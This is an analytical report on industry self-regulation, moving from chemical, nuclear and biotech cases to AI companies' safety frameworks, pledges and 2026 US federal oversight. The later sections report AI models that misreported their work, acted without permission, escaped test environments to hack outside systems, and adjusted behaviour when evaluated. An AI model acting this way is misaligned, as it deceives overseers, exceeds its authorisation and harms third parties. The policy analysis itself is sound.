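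The distributors accepted this discipline because Responsible Care already required chemical manufacturers to audit them. Each manufacturer did so differently, so a common audit saved the distributors trouble. Nash also describes a study of 16 medium-sized companies in Responsible Care, which were apparently stricter with their business partners than with themselves. The programme's effect inside their own plants ranged from almost nothing to a complete change of approach, but all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals, and several had dropped distributors that fell short.

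Evidence from China also suggests that pressure from customers matters. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms certified to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which cover matters such as quality control and environmental management. How fully each firm chose to comply depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, what penalties it expected from them, and its own capabilities. Customers can therefore supply sanctions that a trade association lacks, but only for conduct they care about, and few buyers of corn seed would have paid extra to protect their neighbours from resistant beetles.

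The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research held without formal sanctions, but it was short and required much less than a permanent code would.

The best evidence for independent checking comes from Gujarat. The most disappointing result comes from Responsible Care, where compulsory certification had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. King was more hopeful, writing that outside verification and a new system of discipline seemed to have helped. He cited a study in which Responsible Care members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. But that study appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can have captured little of the requirement's effect. The later before-and-after comparisons by Vidovic, Li and their colleagues are better evidence.

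### Harm that shows in time

Harm that appears early helps companies learn, in addition to the reasons to be careful that the other six conditions give them. Contaminated lettuce makes people ill within days or weeks, which helped the Californian growers see that their water rules were too weak. The harm from trans fats and resistant rootworms did not appear early enough to serve as a similar warning.

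Fisheries offer unusually good conditions for self-regulation. King describes how fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, limited their own catches of tuna and lobster and earned more because the lobsters they left in the sea produced more eggs. Overfishing hurt the fishermen themselves, and they could stop in time for the stock to recover. People who live near a chemical plant, by contrast, cannot correct its mistakes by changing their own habits.

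An industry trying to prevent a catastrophe needs smaller events to learn from. Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns, which are frequent enough to compare and seldom hurt anyone, but these counts did not prevent the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Makers of synthetic DNA have even less to learn from, because a supplier that fills a dangerous order may not find out until somebody uses the product.

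### Six attempts to restrain a technology

Loke looked for past cases in which scientists or companies tried to govern a risky technology with little help from government. He started with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and settled on six. Two of them, Asilomar and gene synthesis screening, appear in earlier sections. The others were the physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Germany, the biology journals that tried to hold back dangerous findings after 2001, and efforts in synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

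The two most successful efforts at self-regulation were Asilomar and the physicists' campaign to keep nuclear research secret. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement of how carbon interacts with neutrons, and the National Academy of Sciences then arranged with journals to filter sensitive papers. The pressure came from the war, and there seems to have been no threat of regulation. Szilard could also approach many of the important physicists in person.

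Loke found five factors that made such efforts more likely: a vivid danger, a threat of regulation, a small field, support from respected scientists, and support from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers. Asilomar had nearly all of them. The efforts in nanotechnology, which lacked a vivid danger, and synthetic biology, which lacked gatekeepers, both failed. The journals' own efforts had low to moderate success.

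Most accounts of self-regulation pay too little attention to gatekeepers, outsiders who control access to something a firm or laboratory wants. For example, a journal can refuse a paper, and a manufacturer can drop a distributor, without a trade association's permission.

Loke studied what makes people attempt self-governance, not whether the attempts reduce risk. Four of his six cases come from biology, he rated the cases subjectively, and he doubts how far the lessons generalise. After the most successful efforts, the government turned the private rules into public ones, as Congress did for nuclear research in 1946 and the NIH did after Asilomar.

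### Standards that help an industry grow

Self-regulation has a better record at getting new industries started. In 1904, American towns used more than 600 different fire hose fittings, and crews who came to help fight Baltimore's great fire that year found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Every manufacturer and fire department had reason to fix this problem, and a common standard fixed it.

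Similarly, engineers in open working groups wrote the protocols that let computers exchange data over the internet, and these prevailed over a rival set from ISO. Nobody had to inspect computers for compliance, because a machine that did not follow the protocols could not connect.

California's hydrogen cars show what can happen when standards come late. A 2005 plan proposed 250 fuelling stations and eventually 20,000 vehicles. The state spent about $125 million and ended up with roughly 50 stations and 9,000 vehicles. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, did not publish its hydrogen safety code until 2011, and California adopted it only in 2014, so early developers had no common template to show the officials who issued permits. Expensive technology and a shortage of customers probably did more damage than the late code.

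Hydrogen codes and the American oil industry's standards for building wells also address safety. When hydraulic fracturing spread in the 2000s, many governments had few rules for it and later adopted many of the industry's standards. This is good evidence that the standards were practical, but it does not show how many leaks they prevented.

Success with compatibility is therefore only weak evidence that firms can regulate their own safety. A firm loses customers at once if it uses the wrong plug, but it may be able to charge less by skipping a precaution and suffer nothing for years. AI developers also depend less on one another's equipment than hydrogen companies do, so compatibility gives them less reason to agree.

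### Promises in a race

Most of the older schemes applied to established industries, where no single prize went to the firm that finished first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study safety promises in a race between two teams for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster in which it loses all its gains.

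Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and a careful team needs 100 rounds to win it. A reckless team moves one and a half times as fast but has a 50% chance of disaster. Leaving out the small sums that teams earn along the way, their average gains per round are:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| A careful team gains | 50 | 0 |
| A reckless team gains | 75 | 37.5 |

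Two careful teams finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 a round. A reckless team beats a careful one in about 67 rounds, which would earn it 150 a round, but it loses everything half the time, so it averages 75. A team does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, yet two reckless teams end up with less than two careful ones.

The dilemma, in which teams choose recklessness although they would do better if all were careful, arises only when the chance of disaster lies between two limits. Both limits depend on *s*, the reckless team's speed relative to a careful team's. Below 1 − 1/*s*, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful behaviour spreads without any rules, because a team equally likely to meet a reckless or a careful rival does better by being careful. For *s* = 1.5, the limits are about 33% and 78%.

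Han and colleagues then let the teams promise to be careful before the race begins. A promise binds only if both make it. A team that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, which either its rival or an outside institution imposes. A team that openly declines to promise faces no penalty. The version with punishment by rivals has five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to promise? | Conduct in the race |
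|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful if the rival also promises, otherwise reckless; punishes a cheat |
| Non-enforcer | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always reckless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always reckless |
| Independent careful team | No | Always careful |

In the model, 100 teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Open risk-takers prevail when risk is low, enforcers when it is somewhat higher, and independent careful teams when it is highest.

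Enforcers succeed because they do not let anyone exploit their caution. In the example with a 50% risk, if a team declines to promise, an enforcer races just as recklessly, so the team gains 37.5 instead of 75. Two enforcers gain 50 each. Cheating also fails if punishment slows the cheat a lot and the enforcer only a little. In one version, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer still wins. If punishing instead slows the enforcer by a full unit, the enforcer stops moving and some cheats survive.

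Promises work better than a blanket penalty on recklessness in two situations. When punishment is strong and burdens the punisher little, a blanket penalty suppresses risk-taking even at low risk, where both teams would gain from it. When punishment burdens the punisher heavily, a blanket penalty leaves much of the recklessness at intermediate risk, and promises reduce it further. The pattern was similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Compared with having no rules, promises help only at intermediate risk, because at other levels the teams already do what benefits them jointly. Promises outperform blanket rules largely because the regulator doesn't know the risk in advance. A regulator that did could penalise recklessness only where it did harm.

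But "what suits them jointly" leaves out everybody else. At a 20% risk of disaster, two reckless teams expect to win 8,000 between them in 67 rounds, or about 120 a round, compared with 100 for careful teams. That advantage would disappear if a disaster also caused the public a loss of more than about 6,700, two-thirds of the prize. The freedom to decline the promise, which counts as a benefit in the model, would then let teams impose a loss on outsiders.

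The model also assumes that teams find out when a rival cheats, and it covers promises between only two teams. In earlier work without promises, the range of conditions in which careful behaviour spreads by itself disappeared as more teams joined the race. Han and colleagues describe the commitments in their model as closer to enforceable law than to an ordinary voluntary code, and suggest that a global race would probably need an international institution to enforce them. Their result supports letting companies choose whether to sign, provided that someone can punish those that sign and then cheat.

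### A short and selective record

Eight schemes are too few to show how much each of the seven conditions matters, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. INPO had most of them, and no comparable industry had the same set minus one, which would have helped isolate the effect of the missing condition. The studies of Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act cover far more plants, but they measure pollution and legal compliance, not rare disasters.

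The famous examples also come from a biased sample. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash counted about seven with environmental codes. Researchers study industries that tried to regulate themselves, and people retell Asilomar and INPO because they seem to have ended well. Industries that discussed a code and gave up leave little evidence. Most of the cases are also American, and American regulators and courts may have applied pressure that companies elsewhere would not face.

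Very few of these technologies could do widespread, irreversible harm. Recombinant DNA might have been an exception, but most of the early experiments turned out to pose little danger. Synthetic DNA may be another, though no known attack has tested the industry's screening. Nuclear power is the closest example with a long record, but its industry body has always had a licensing agency behind it.

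## AI companies' own safety frameworks and pledges

Frontier AI developers have largely decided for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Laws now require some developers to publish a framework, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

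### From threshold to decision

A framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that would make ordinary precautions inadequate. The company tests its models against these thresholds. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and senior people decide whether to go ahead.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer should do.

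| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, and security against theft | A strong argument that misuse or theft of the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to design new weapons of this kind | Similar protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument, but covering well-funded attackers too |
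| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Published reports on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all on AI itself | Logs of all critical development work, ambitious security research, and outside review | Strong arguments covering thieves backed by major states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

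OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and while it is developing one that reaches the Critical threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and also ties them to security and deployment measures.

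Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The tests may also mislead. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic lists a similar worry among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

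At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety experts makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

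Anthropic's leaders can also change the rules, and the company issued nine versions of them in less than three years. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company has to publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first.

The policy provides for outside checks that are, on paper, much better than those at the Peanut Corporation of America. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on AI companies for all its income. It sees a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and can publish its criticisms. However, Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.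 The trust can also request one.

About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

### A threshold met in a prospectus

Much depends on how Anthropic interprets the AI research threshold. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and the productivity of each unit of it both triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Double that pace would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year.

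Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July text makes clear that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating.

Even so, Anthropic soon decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

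As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But Anthropic must commission an outside review only if it concludes that a model in the report has crossed the threshold, so the uncertain assessment of a single model may matter more than the confident one about the company. It is also significant that the admission appeared in a prospectus, because a company can be held liable for misleading investors there but can't be sued merely for applying its own safety policy too generously.

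### Pledges to governments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

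In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. These reports are useful, but they provide far less oversight than the two-week inspections that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations carried out at every American nuclear plant.

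At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, though some missed the February 2025 deadline. Their most demanding promise was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from them, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately judged whether each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it met each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

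The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple met four. Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies had published nothing that counted toward it. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) The second-weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, at 34%.

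Companies scored highest, at 92%, on helping people identify AI-generated sound and images. Many got these points only because they made no models that generate either, but the eight that made such models still averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

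Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Membership didn't necessarily make them behave better. The members include the largest AI developers, which can afford more staff to work on safety and write about it, and some of the other companies hardly develop models.

In December 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded eight AI companies. None received higher than a C+ overall or higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

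Such scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company may guard its weights well but score poorly because it sensibly keeps the details private, or score well for a published policy that it ignores. Companies can also earn credit for vague promises that are easy to keep. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not show whether the pledges changed anybody's conduct. King and Lenox could test that for Responsible Care by comparing members with non-members, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

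### Promises that depend on competitors

The largest companies' safety frameworks all include provisions about competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been "medium." Under the revised framework, before relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

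In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision set stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risk. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that pursue the wrong goals inside the company. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

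Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly allowed the company not to follow its own protocols if other developers did not adopt comparable ones.

Anthropic's change went further because its original promise had been stronger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations by itself. It still promises to delay in two situations:

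- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A delay would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the policy allows the company to delay but does not require it. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and others made in Seoul, which did not depend on what rivals did.

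Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

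One company can reasonably argue that most of the risk would remain if it stopped alone, but the argument is troubling when every company uses it. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 10%. Each can truthfully say that 8% would remain if it stopped alone, but if all five carry on for that reason, the risk stays at 10%. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms and to report what it has done to press for regulation.

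Conditional promises often succeeded in Han and colleagues' model of a technology race, but in that model a team could slow down a rival that cheated. Anthropic has no such power over OpenAI or Google. It may not know whether its conditions apply, since it admits it will often lack the information it needs about competitors.

A less generous explanation is that Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because the promise was becoming likely to constrain it. Only two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. In its defence, earlier versions had also let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Outsiders who thought the old promise was firm had overlooked this.

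Smaller revisions raise the same suspicion. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a new model for the first time.

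Other changes made the policy stricter, or at least more open. The 2026 rewrite introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and an April revision let the trust demand outside reviews. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it. Overall, the revisions have made Anthropic tell the public more but given it more freedom to decide what to do.

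### Models held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently accepted competitive delays for the sake of safety. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It would also proceed without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

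This was a real sacrifice, though customers would also have disliked a model that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore overlapped with the public's more than it would have for a model that was pleasant to use but good at designing weapons. Neither fault falls within the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracks, so the decision seems to have depended more on the safety staff's judgement than on a threshold.

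Political pressure may have helped too. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, where they signed a voluntary agreement, the White House accord. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, links that pause to the company's disclosure that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions. In some cases they had accessed government websites without authorisation.

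OpenAI's testing and supervision had failed to prevent incidents involving its models. A BBC report excerpted by lamplighter (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, says the incidents happened in June but became public only in late September. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but wrote that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing." He was still waiting for OpenAI to answer his questions about an earlier model.

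In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No security incident had prompted the delay.

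Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to alignment and other projects at the same time. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose half its lead by waiting six weeks. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much later Anthropic will start than it otherwise would have, because only the company knows its original schedule and whether everything else was ready.

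*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. One day's share price is weak evidence, and the rise fits two different explanations. Investors may value a reputation for caution, which would make Anthropic's promises cheaper to keep and so easier to believe. Or they may have concluded that the delay would hardly affect the business.

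In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that good practices spread through a "race to the top." Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so they can act as gatekeepers, much like the large pharmaceutical companies that pressed DNA suppliers to screen orders.

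Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in. He mainly objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, while even its best safety practices remain "woefully inadequate." Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it, but he considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

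Employees can judge models that outsiders never see, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and at least 200 employees must be able to read the full risk reports. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already described, though the company itself decides when that has happened.

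## The US federal government and frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves chose to hold models back. Congress has not agreed on a safety law for frontier AI, so the Trump administration has instead used early access to new models, export controls, and a voluntary accord with the companies.

### Access before release

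In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Formally, a developer can therefore refuse access, or release a model even if it worries the officials who tested it.

Testing before release is useful because some mistakes are hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Government specialists may also recognise dangers that a company's staff would miss, because they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

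The arrangement resembles the FDA's voluntary consultation on engineered crops, but it is less open. For each crop, the FDA publishes a letter and a memo on the evidence. The Information, a technology news site, reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not release information about their AI testing framework. The public therefore has little official information about how thorough the tests are or what happens when a model does badly.

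There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of test questions about weapons would let companies train their models to pass and might give criminals ideas. But officials could disclose how long the testers had and whether the developer fixed the faults they found without creating either risk.

Thirty days is also a maximum, and it is short compared with the 180 days the FDA would normally have to evaluate a new food ingredient under its 2026 proposal. A month may be enough to run tests that officials have already prepared, but it leaves little time to study how a model behaves over weeks of independent work. And because the period counts back from release, a model that a company keeps for its own research might never come under the framework. That gap is serious if the danger lies in AI that speeds up AI research, because a company can use such AI without releasing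 it.

How much testing burdens a developer depends on whether it delays the launch. If officials test the model while the company is preparing to release it anyway, the burden may be close to zero. A company that has to wait an extra month falls behind its competitors, unless they have to wait too.

### Two models withdrawn

Export controls let the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. On 12 June 2026 the department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls can also disrupt an AI company's business at home, because the company serves customers in many countries over the internet and because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

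With OpenAI, the government got its way by asking. The company initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A forced withdrawal can be a heavy penalty. If two models brought in $20 million a day, losing them for 19 days would cost $380 million, more than the $300 million that the Peach Bottom shutdown cost its owner. A $10 million precaution would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a withdrawal by about 2.6 percentage points.

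But this gives companies a reason to take the right precautions only if they know which conduct officials will punish. Nuclear utilities could see that regulators had closed Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty. A developer that has to guess what will alarm the Commerce Department may decide that the $10 million is better spent on lobbyists.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

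In October 2026, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published the analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. It describes the result as a licensing system in practice, regardless of the June order's wording.

There is a good case for calling this licensing. A licensing authority can refuse or withdraw permission, and the Commerce Department in effect withdrew it from two models. Early access lets officials object before a release, and export controls let them enforce the objection. Any developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models will hesitate to refuse a government request.

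On the other hand, a licence normally involves published criteria, an application, a decision and a way to appeal. Running a nuclear reactor requires a licence, but the June order creates no general duty for AI developers to obtain one. One forced withdrawal and one request are not much of a system, and they could equally be emergency measures added to light-touch oversight.

Federal officials have shown that they can take a model off the market, which is a licensing authority's strongest sanction, but companies have no published criteria of the kind that would normally tell them how to avoid it. The lack of criteria lets officials act quickly when a new model surprises them, whereas a detailed rule might be out of date within months.

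Without published criteria, favouritism is also hard to rule out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a "MAGA bogeyman" because of his calls to slow AI development. That does not show that politics influenced the June withdrawal, but published criteria would let officials show that they had treated Anthropic as they would treat any other company. A predictable rule would have some appeal for the companies too, as it did for Biogen when it helped Cambridge write a new ordinance.

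### Six companies and one page of terms

The third instrument, the White House accord, requires more of the companies' own staff and less of the government. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The list omits Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but includes Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train models.

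The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The document has one page of terms and one page of signatures.

The signing followed several incidents involving AI models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

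The executives agreed on four layers of "controls and audits":

| Layer | What each company should do | What the accord does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results should stop a release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any faults | Whether the team can overrule the people building the model |
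| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outside body assess the same things | Who chooses and pays the auditor, what it may see, and who may read its report |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure problems get fixed | What makes a director independent, and what happens if a problem remains |

The first layer improves on the June framework in one respect by covering training as well as release. Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They do not include automated AI research, which Anthropic and OpenAI both track in their own frameworks, though monitoring a model's alignment could reveal some of the same dangers.

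Events at OpenAI show why the second layer needs more than a designated team. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the newspaper's account of company emails, which says that executives pressed for faster testing and the security checks fell short. Managers at Peach Bottom also ignored their engineers, but those engineers could at least turn to a regulator with the power to close the plant.

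In the third layer, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work "as intended," and so cannot object that the company's standards are too low. Responsible Care's auditors had the same limitation, and a developer that sets itself an easy standard could pass every year. If companies also choose and pay their auditors, they may get the kind of leniency that the researchers found in Gujarat. The option of using an "evaluator" also leaves room for interpretation, since a firm that specialises in testing models may know little about checking a company's security or its staff's work.

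The fourth layer, a committee of directors, can be only as independent as the people who appoint the directors allow. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose board also oversees rocket and satellite businesses. Anthropic has an unusual safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing its directors.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee, and Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews. For these two companies, the accord's main effect may be to make existing arrangements harder to abandon. A company can revise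 its own policy fairly quietly, but breaking a promise made jointly with five other companies and the president would attract attention if it became known.

The accord also avoids a weakness of the companies' own frameworks, which let them relax if competitors are careless. The signatories committed to the four layers "regardless of whether this is required of companies." Companies can more easily stay careful in a race when their competitors are bound by the same terms. In Han and colleagues' model, though, mutual promises held up because a team that broke one was punished with a loss of speed.

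### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories did not agree on penalties or on publishing the auditors' findings, so a company could skip one of the four steps without the public being able to tell. The nuclear industry's inspectors also keep their grades secret, but they alert the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to serious problems. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors.

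Existing law might give the promise a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when firms broke their published privacy policies. It might be able to use the same power against an AI company that claimed to have an independent auditor and had none. A company with a friendly auditor would be much harder to catch, because the promise is worded so generally.

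Asked about the dangers, the president said that frontier models would be used for good, and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them." He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and does not seem to have had the FTC in mind. The agencies he mentioned pursue criminals and foreign threats, usually after something has gone wrong, and none routinely inspects how a developer tests its models.

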